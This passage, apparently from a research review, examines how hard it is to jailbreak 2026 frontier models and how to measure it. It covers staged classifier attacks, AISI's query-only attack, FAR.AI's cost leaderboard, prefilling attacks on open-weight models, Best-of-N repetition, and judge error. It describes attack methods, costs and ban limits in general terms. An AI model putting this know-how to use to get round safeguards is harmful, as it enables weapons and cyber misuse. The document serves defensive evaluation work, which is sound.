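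A bug bounty can miss jailbreaks that specialists would find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but expert testers outside it did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Patching after an attack

A classifier is also quicker to update than a chatbot. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could defend a model by waiting for an attack and then training against it. They used six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and gradual escalation, against three models protected by Llama Guard 2, an open input classifier from Meta. For each strategy, the defender saw as few as one successful jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and the defender fine-tuned the classifier on them.

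After the defender saw one example of each attack strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell more than 240-fold. Peng and colleagues also tested variants the defender had not seen, such as a different code in place of the original cipher, and the success rate of those fell more than 15-fold. Refusals of ordinary requests hardly rose, partly because the researchers adjusted the threshold to keep refusals steady.

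The imitations greatly improved the fine-tuned classifier, which let through about 12% of attacks across both test sets without them and about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per strategy. Text-pattern filters that a language model wrote from the same examples also blocked known attacks well but were much worse at blocking variants, so a trained classifier apparently learns something more general than the wording.

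These results suggest that a jailbreak may work only briefly once it has been used. Suppose an attacker needs 30 hours to find a method and the provider patches it two days after its first use. An attacker who needs help every week for a year would have to find a new method dozens of times and would run out of easy ideas. The patch would come too late, though, to stop someone who has 20 questions ready and asks them all on the first afternoon. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response suits misuse that requires prolonged access to a jailbroken model, and that it may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm.

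This protection also depends on the provider noticing new jailbreaks. In the experiments, the defender received examples automatically. In practice, a jailbreak that gets past the classifier triggers no alert, so the provider has to find it through slower checks of past conversations, a bug bounty or a public post. Attackers who boast about a method online will lose it quickly, but they may be able to use it for months if they keep it private. The unseen variants in the experiments were also static, so the 15-fold reduction may not hold against an attacker who adapts.

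### A pipeline that stopped every static attack

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) tested attacking the layers of a defence one by one. The researchers added input and output classifiers to an open model, Qwen3-14B. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly dangerous requests, three standard attacks had a 0% success rate against the best pipeline, but a staged attack designed for such pipelines succeeded on 71% of the requests.

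Finding the attack took 507 hours of computing time on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is just under $1,300, which a medium-effort attacker with the skill to build the attack could afford. McKenzie and colleagues developed a cheaper version entirely on a different pipeline of their own. It succeeded on 33% of requests after 15 chip-hours.

However, the pipeline was unlike Anthropic's. Its classifier was an ordinary language model, Gemma 2, given written instructions and a few examples but no training on attacks. It read each answer only after the model had finished, and McKenzie and colleagues say their cheaper attack would fail against a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it. In the 71% result, the attacker could see which layer had blocked each attempt. On the other hand, the pipeline was allowed to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more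 than a commercial service could.

The 71% is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier resists attacks once developers have trained it on jailbreaks, though it does confirm that static tests can mislead. Training on harmful examples helps only if the examples are good. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier that Google fine-tuned from Gemma 2, did worse than Gemma 2 with its instructions and without that fine-tuning.

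McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one layer at a time. They recommend that providers make all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell whether the model or a classifier stopped them.

### The automated attack on deployed classifiers

The strongest evidence against trained classifiers comes from AISI. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) attacked the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse in November 2025. Their program found a universal jailbreak for both. The only feedback it received was whether each input was blocked, which is less information than most earlier automated attacks needed.

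Breaking Constitutional Classifiers took 660,000 queries and about $330 in usage, and breaking GPT-5's input classifier took 800,000 queries and about $210. Davies and colleagues then asked harmful questions that had not been used to find the attacks and scored the answers against a list of specific technical details. Without the attack, the average score was zero on both systems. With it, non-empty answers from Claude averaged 25.5%, or 68% with some simple further prompting, and those from GPT-5 averaged 75.6%. Taking the best of 50 tries at each question raised the scores for the stronger attacks to 80.4% on Claude and 94.3% on GPT-5.

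A medium-effort attacker could easily afford the $330 price of this attack, but that figure leaves out most of the work. According to UK AISI's accompanying post, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. AISI has not published the code or the attack strings, and it has held back some details of the method. If somebody released a working program, other attackers would not have to repeat that research, and their cost would be much closer to $330.

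The accounts were also exempt from bans. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that, under realistic conditions, many systems would ban users for so many blocked queries. If half of the 660,000 queries were blocked and the provider closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts, whereas a medium-effort attacker can replace only a few.

The program attacked only the classifiers. To get past the model's own refusals, Davies and colleagues used a simple human-written jailbreak. AISI, which has broken every model it has tested, remarks that such jailbreaks are "much easier to develop" than attacks on the classifiers. Although the attack beat the trained classifiers in this experiment, they made it expensive, rather than the model's own refusals.

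Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced the attack and have developed measures against it. The test on Claude took place on 27 November 2025, four days before Anthropic began a month-long trial of its new probe-based system on real traffic, so the attack presumably faced an older version. Neither paper shows how the new system would have done against it.

### What bans and traffic monitoring add

Training determines how often an attempt succeeds, while bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose the provider closes an account after ten blocked attempts, and attempts succeed independently at the rates in Anthropic's comparison of layers. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of attempts succeeded, so the attacker would get at least one answer from an account 78% of the time. With both classifiers, 0.5% succeeded, so the chance would be about 5%, or 22% for someone who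 used five accounts in turn. Bans would add little protection to a weak classifier, because the attacker would usually succeed before losing the account. A strong classifier without bans eventually fails, as it did when AISI had hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Adaptive attackers would do better than this, but the calculation helps to explain why the public results differ so much from AISI's. Anthropic's week-long challenge tested the classifiers, without patching, against people who mostly worked by hand and sent about 900 messages each. AISI's program sent more than 700 times as many. The classifiers held up in Anthropic's challenge mostly because of their training, and AISI's program succeeded largely because there was no enforcement.

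A strict rule on bans would also ban some honest users. If a system wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, a customer who sends 10,000 will be blocked about five times, and a chemist or virologist probably many more. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms were more common on chemistry questions. Providers therefore have to look for patterns, such as an account sending thousands of slightly different versions of the same text, instead of simply counting blocks.

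AISI recommends this kind of monitoring across many requests because it doubts that better classifiers alone can stop its attack. The search for a jailbreak produces an obvious pattern across queries, even when each query looks like meaningless noise. How well such monitoring works is still in dispute, and *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) gives a pessimistic assessment of systems that group similar requests.

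Monitoring is least useful when the attacker develops the attack on another system, as with the IHO attacker trained on Qwen2.5. The version of STACK that McKenzie and colleagues prepared on their own machines needed no more than 40 queries per harmful request on the target system. They suggest that providers make this harder by training their classifiers on private data and not releasing closely related ones, so that attackers have nothing similar to practise on.

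## What does it cost to jailbreak the models of 2026?

Someone who attacks a commercial chatbot faces the refusals the model learned in training, the classifiers around it and the threat of a ban, all at once. Outside testers can measure how much time or money it takes to get through, but because they mostly face the same combination, they can rarely tell how much of that is due to adversarial training. For the models of 2026, published results range from success in 15 minutes with a prompt copied from social media to no success with any of 1,500 different attacks.

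### Hours of expert work

Davies gave the times of ten minutes and seven hours for two models released six months apart. In the same talk, Davies said the AISI team needed about five hours to jailbreak a single model for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. This second comparison is more informative because a model's general intelligence can't explain a 30-fold difference within the same model. Davies attributes the difference to companies' decision to concentrate their protections on a narrow set of requests.

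A contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan provides similar evidence. Models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but the improvement was small compared with the 40-fold gain between the two models. Davies concludes that targeted investment by companies drove most of the progress.

Davies uses "investment" to mean both separate classifiers and extra training for robustness, so we can't tell from the times which of them helped more. The ten-minute figure may better reflect what the model's own training achieved, since companies usually build their classifiers for a few very dangerous subjects. In that case, most of the five hours would have been spent getting past protections specific to biology. But the developer may also have trained the model harder on biology than on anything else.

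The team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours to jailbreak those from others.

The talk predates the models of 2026, but more recent jailbreak times are also measured in hours. The Star reported from AISI that getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours. The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 often took hours too, although its testers had privileged access. Davies expected attackers to keep improving alongside defenders, so both sides may have improved even if jailbreak times have stayed roughly constant.

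### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI measures the cost of a jailbreak in dollars. For the first edition of its leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models in late June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They used 1,500 attacks assembled from their 67 building blocks. A program chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

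Each of the five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) had 72 harmful requests. Half were technical questions with hardly any legitimate use, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks for each model and domain:

1. Try the attack on eight requests and keep it if it works on at least four.
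2. Try it on 24 different requests and keep it if it works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests and call it a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75%.

An answer counted only if three automatic judges agreed that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain.

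| Model | Random attacks (of 1,000) | Expert's attacks (of 500) | Average spending per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Someone with that expert's experience would therefore have had about a three-in-four chance of succeeding against Grok 4.5 with their first combination, and a little under a one-in-two chance against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model, and tailoring could have raised these chances.

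Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of the expert's attacks and the random ones across the five domains for Grok and Gemini, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.93. Expertise apparently made attacks on existing weak points more reliable, without revealing many new ones.

### What the dollar figures measure

The averages of $58 and $278 come from dividing what the team spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for somebody who tries the attacks in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Their formula is roughly

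$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\;\big[8+\bar{s}\,(103-8)\big]\;\frac{N}{W}\;R$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt and $\bar{s}$ is the share of attacks that pass a quick check on eight requests. An attack that passes goes on to a full test with 103 requests, enough to be statistically confident that it is universal. $N$ is the number of attacks in the pool and $W$ is the number that should pass both stages. $R$ is at least 1, and it raises the cost if the successful attacks are mostly copies of the same idea, because such attacks give the searcher fewer separate chances.

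Suppose an attempt costs ten cents, a tenth of attacks pass the quick check, one in 50 passes both stages and $R$ is 1. Testing one attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, or $1.75, and finding a universal jailbreak costs about $88. The actual estimates were of the same order:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
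| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, which is apparently the average spent per jailbreak found. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by that measure, but in the estimates for a single attacker it was the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. The announcement also states that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but that figure covers any attack that was universal in at least one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology.

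The ranking of the models is more reliable than the estimated prices. Grok was the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, under every variation of the formula that Timm and colleagues tried. An attacker who skipped the quick check and ran the full test on every attack would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. These amounts are still mostly within a medium-effort budget.

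These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover model use but not the attacker's working hours or any accounts lost to bans. In the example above, the attacker would send nearly 900 openly harmful requests before succeeding, and a provider might well notice. On the other hand, someone with 20 questions doesn't need to test an attack on 103 others first.

### What it means that a model "held"

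Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in the sense that none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any domain. FAR.AI's estimate is that finding one with its toolkit, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. This figure comes from a standard statistical rule. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every thousand do, since

$$(1-0.003)^{1000}\approx 0.05$$

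For a model with no successes, Timm and colleagues therefore set $W$ to 3 instead of zero and calculated the cost as before. The resulting minimum is $14,200 for every model and domain in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. This figure mostly reflects how long they searched, so we can't tell from it whether Claude is harder to break than GPT, or whether a universal jailbreak would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

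The absence of biology jailbreaks is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because the automatic judges missed a third of the successful ones in a sample that people checked. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% on average, below the 75% required. But the judges also missed 27% of the successful explosives jailbreaks, and the team still found universal jailbreaks there, so the strongest attacks probably produce answers that the judges miss less often. The judges probably missed few jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, since people read 200 answers from two slightly older ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

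A more serious limitation is that every attack was static. Fixed combinations of mostly public techniques are close to what adversarial training on known attacks is supposed to stop, since only the combination is new. Two companies can evidently stop nearly all such combinations, at least in these domains. Their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all of them.

It is less clear how the models resist jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The researchers mainly recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and activations, filtering its inputs and outputs, and training it to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. A model could score zero on the leaderboard because either its refusals or its classifiers are excellent,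 even if the other is mediocre.

Grok 4.5 resisted the expert's universal jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3 only in biology. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, including chemistry, there were at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3. Either a biology classifier or refusal training concentrated on biology would produce this pattern.

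In its *AI Insights* for August 2026, F5, a company that sells security products, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last among the models it tests.

### Known attacks on open-weight models

Not every company patches the jailbreaks that circulate publicly. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, through its developer's official API. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort.

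Two other attacks each worked on 99.6% of requests. One invented a user with special authorisation and took about 45 minutes to develop. The other used prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, and took about two and a half hours. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Adversarial training should at least block published prompts, and doing so takes little data. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of an attack to train a classifier that stopped nearly all others of the same kind. DeepSeek either didn't train its model against the old jailbreak or did so without effect, and outsiders can't tell which. The result is therefore poor evidence that such training fails. It is better evidence that a perfect score on direct requests means little, because a model can refuse every plain request and still comply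 when a request is disguised with a jailbreak that has been public since the previous version.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had much the same problem in November. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found that it complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they began each of its answers with the same short piece of text. This attack, called prefilling, was already well known. In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues had used latent adversarial training to make a small Llama model much more resistant to it, though nobody has shown that the same training works as well on a model as large as Kimi.

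Companies that only sell access to a model can stop customers from prefilling its answers, which means writing the beginning of them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi's weights, and anyone who runs their own copy can prefill whatever they like without facing a provider's filters or bans. Training is then almost the only protection left, and releasing a patched version doesn't replace the copies people already have.

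An attacker with the weights can also remove the training by fine-tuning the model, as Wang and colleagues point out. This takes little money or skill for a small model, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, and fine-tuning it probably requires more hardware and expertise than most medium-effort attackers have. Making the model resist prefilling could still stop attackers who can't fine-tune it, at least until someone else publishes a version with the refusals removed.

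Moonshot also tried to make jailbreaks less useful to attackers by reducing its new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). An evaluation of the earlier Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, published by NIST, the US standards agency, shows why comparisons of jailbreak costs should account for what each model can do. Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, but it was much worse at hacking than the best American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

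Attackers can choose whichever model suits them. FAR.AI's staff did so when they built the leaderboard, using a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests and supply the sample answers for the judges' checklists. If DeepSeek is capable enough for an attacker's project, the attacker needs only the 15 minutes it takes to jailbreak it, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their own defences. Strong safeguards on the best models therefore matter most for tasks that weaker models can't do.

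### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

A jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 a few weeks before FAR.AI tested it. Anthropic had built Fable 5 on a more powerful model, Mythos 5, and added safeguards to keep ordinary users from accessing its most dangerous cyber abilities. *Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that unlocked some of those abilities, including finding vulnerabilities in software.

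On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no way of checking its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. F5's July 2026 bulletin describes the measure as a Commerce Department directive. Both the bulletin and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* report that the government later lifted the controls. Fable 5 was back in service by the week of 13 July, when FAR.AI tested it through Anthropic's API.

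Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5 in June, but FAR.AI found no successful attack in July. Anthropic may have strengthened the model in between, but the results are compatible even if it didn't. Amazon's researchers could look for any weakness, while FAR.AI tried fixed combinations of known techniques and counted an attack as successful only if it worked on three-quarters of the requests in a domain.

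The few days between release and discovery set only a loose upper limit on the effort. Amazon has skilled security researchers, so a lone attacker might have needed longer. The line between allowed and blocked requests is also harder to defend in cybersecurity than in chemical weapons, because programmers have good reasons to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. A safeguard that blocked all such requests would make the model useless to many customers.

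### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a similar problem the following month. It first limited access to GPT-5.6, then released it publicly on 9 July with a system card that summarised AISI's tests. Forlini and Kahn report that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse. Some worked on long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI's testers often developed these jailbreaks within hours.

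However, OpenAI had given the testers privileged access to the system's inner workings, which probably made them faster. Their hours are therefore a lower estimate for someone with black-box access, and the upper end is unknown. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked GPT-5.6 Sol the following week, including in the cyber domain, but a medium-effort attacker who adapts to the model's replies would do better than a fixed list of attacks.

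OpenAI replied that it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but it did not describe the fixes. It described its safeguards as layered, with continuous monitoring of the model's responses and a process for quickly fixing any new jailbreak. It acknowledged that there was "no such thing as perfect security" and expected people to find more jailbreaks. AISI also expected further testing to find similar ones.

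Stanislav Fort, a founder of the security company AISLE who previously worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, objected that patching these jailbreaks was necessary but fixed only "those specific attack instances, not the category as a whole". Whether he is right depends on how OpenAI patched them. Blocking the exact prompts would achieve very little. Training on many generated variants, as Peng and colleagues did, can do more, but AISI expected similar jailbreaks, which suggests that its testers did not think OpenAI had fixed the whole category.

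OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on a very large scale against attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, but AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks within hours. Wallace and colleagues had warned that GPT-Red had practised less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, so the result isn't a direct failure in the area where GPT-Red was strongest. AISI's result also doesn't separate the model's own resistance from that of its classifiers. The training may still have slowed the experts, who might have needed only minutes without it.

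Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace thought people should treat AISI's findings as neither catastrophic nor irrelevant. Cunningham was more concerned that AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities while defenders still rely on slow human decisions about what to fix and contain.

### The newest models in November

By November, OpenAI and Google had newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that one attempt at a single-turn or multi-turn jailbreak gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps the benchmark's contents private so that they stay out of training data. The last column below is calculated from the biological rate, assuming that attempts succeed independently.

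| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

The percentages in the last column assume that attempts are independent, so they are probably too high for someone who repeats similar attacks and could be too low for someone who learns from each refusal. A single break is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't conflict with FAR.AI's finding that the best models of July had none. They do show that some harmful requests still get through on the newest models, and that an attacker who needs only one answer may not need many attempts.

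Gray Swan also held a public contest, Hazard Hunt, from 16 to 27 November. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per attempt. The hardest model to break was GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and the easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. The models were anonymous to the participants, so reputation can't explain the 38-fold difference. But the contest tested each model as a whole, so the developer's training, filters and general approach to risky questions could all have contributed.

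Success was very uneven among the participants. Only 1,179 of them, about 26%, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 messages would have had about a 94% chance of at least one break. Many participants may have given up after a few messages, and some probably spent all their time on the hardest models. Even so, a few skilled people with working methods evidently produced a large share of the breaks, and the average rate overstates how often a typical newcomer would succeed in an evening of attempts.

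## How should robustness against a limited attacker be measured?

Testers of the 2026 models have reported hours of expert work, dollars per jailbreak and the chance that one attempt succeeds. Most papers on adversarial training report only an ASR, often from a single attempt per request. Two models with the same one-attempt ASR of 0.5% can differ greatly against a persistent attacker. After 1,000 attempts per request, one might have complied with nearly every request and the other with only one in five.

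### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt at request $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p_i)^k$, and the success rate for a test set of $n$ requests is the average of these chances:

$$ASR@k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Averaging the $p_i$ before applying the formula overstates the danger whenever some requests are easier to break than others. The table compares two hypothetical models with the same one-attempt rate.

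| | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has $p$ = 0.509% | 0.509% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% of requests have $p$ = 5%, the rest 0.01% | 0.509% | 11% | 19% |

A test that tries each request once can't distinguish these models. With 100 attempts per request, the difference is obvious, because in the second model attacks succeed about five times on each vulnerable request and almost never on the others.

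A tester who has stored many attempts can work out the success rate for any smaller number of them. If $c$ of the $M$ stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a success is

$$1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

With two successes in 100 stored attempts, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 19% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this calculation, warns that the attempts must differ from each other. If an attack sends the same text every time and the model's replies involve no randomness, every attempt gives the same result.

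An attacker who wants a single answer needs only one success in many attempts, but one who wants to reuse a jailbreak through a long project needs it to work nearly every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure for the second case, which counts a request as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of this is $p^k$. A prompt that works 90% of the time will almost certainly work at least once in ten tries, but it has only a 35% chance of working all ten times.

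### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N is the best-known demonstration of what an attacker can achieve through repeated attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) had a program randomly change the letters and capitalization of a request, send each version to the model and stop at the first harmful reply. The attack requires no skill in persuasion and no access to the model beyond its replies.

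On GPT-4o, a run with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the 159 requests. With up to 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had complied with only 0.6% when asked once in plain words. It succeeded on 52% of requests against a model protected by circuit breakers, compared with 94% against Llama 3.1 8B, a closely related model without them.

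The Claude results also show that some requests are much harder to break than others. The first 100 attempts broke 41% of them. If every request had been equally easy to break, $p$ would have been about 0.5% and nearly all would have broken within 1,000 attempts, but 22% were still unbroken after 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues found that success roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts $N$:

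$$-\log(ASR) = a\,N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. They fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the result after 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, across text, images and audio, and tended to be too low for the models that broke most often.

A power law is surprising here, because for any single request the chance of never succeeding shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) raised this puzzle. The explanation lies in the mixture of requests, since the easy ones break early and the later attempts all go to the hard ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the $p_i$ follow a beta distribution,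 a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derive

$$ASR@N \approx 1-(1-ASR@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts in the test. The exponent $\alpha$ comes from the same test data, and it is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero. If 60% of requests break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, for example, about 80% should break within 1,000.

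Feng and colleagues tried this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Their forecasts of success within 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for $k$ attempts, so it predicts no success for any request that failed in all 100 attempts. Its forecasts were wrong by 12 points.

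They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the budget. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text were at first less successful than a model trained to write suffixes, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffix-writing model on 75%. A developer who compared the two on single attempts would have prepared for the attack that is weaker over many attempts.

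The exact shape of the curve is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent acceleration at large $N$ to small test sets. This is a reason to be careful with forecasts far beyond the number of attempts tested.

Developers also need to know about failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues looked at the probability that each of many prompts would produce dangerous instructions, which is above zero even for prompts that a model nearly always refuses. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts. Their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000.

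Even if a forecast is off by a factor of ten, a developer can still use it to tell whether to expect one failure a day or one a year. All these forecasts assume that the attacker keeps generating attempts in the same way, so they work for a program that repeatedly shuffles letters but not for a person who thinks of a new approach after the twentieth refusal.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

Papers often compare success rates that come from very different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The study's attack had 392 attempts at each request, while GCG had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so it is hard to tell from these two rates which attack is better.

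The same problem affects claims that a jailbreak works at all. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, with about 50 attempts each, had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies did not use identical judges, but an elaborate attack evidently has to beat simple repetition before its success can be credited to its design.

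Chouldechova and colleagues also object to the requests in some tests. One set included ten prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven and clearly would not in two. Training a model to refuse such prompts would lower its ASR without making anyone safer.

### Judge error

Nearly all large tests use an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the reported rate is on average

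$$ASR_{reported} = s\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

If a well-defended model has a true attack success rate of 1%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, the measured rate will be 3.9%. About three-quarters of the answers counted as successes will have been flagged wrongly. This share grows as the defence improves, because there are more harmless answers to misjudge.

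Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives much more damaging. If the judge had an independent 3% chance of labeling each harmless reply harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would seem to fail on 95% of requests within 100 attempts. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar replies, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a test with many attempts still needs a very accurate judge.

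In principle, a tester can solve the equation for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{ASR_{reported}-f}{s-f}$$

At low rates the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the tester in the example believed $f$ was 2.5% instead of 3%, the estimate would be 1.6% instead of 1%. Having people read every flagged answer is safer, and it is practical when a defence is good enough that few answers are flagged.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. HarmBench's purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models caught 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions given to these models, which may partly explain their lower catch rates.

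Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, which for the HarmBench classifier means lowering it by about a sixth. But that share depends on the proportion of all answers that are harmful. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the 596 answers were harmful and that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If a model's true ASR were 1%, the measured ASR would be about 17%, and the correction would lower it only to 14%. The correction therefore fails for models with a very low true ASR, which adversarial training is supposed to produce.

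In another experiment, Gao added a polite refusal to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. The added sentence reversed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose judges' correct verdicts, but hardly affected the classifier. Refusal training could accidentally have a similar effect if it taught a model to apologise and then answer anyway.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest of these audits, with 6,642 human-rated answers. A judge based on StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, had flagged all of them as harmful, but the human raters agreed on only 22%. On a balanced selection of the answers, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the judges' accuracy over a whole test would be much higher, but the disputed answers determine the ASR.

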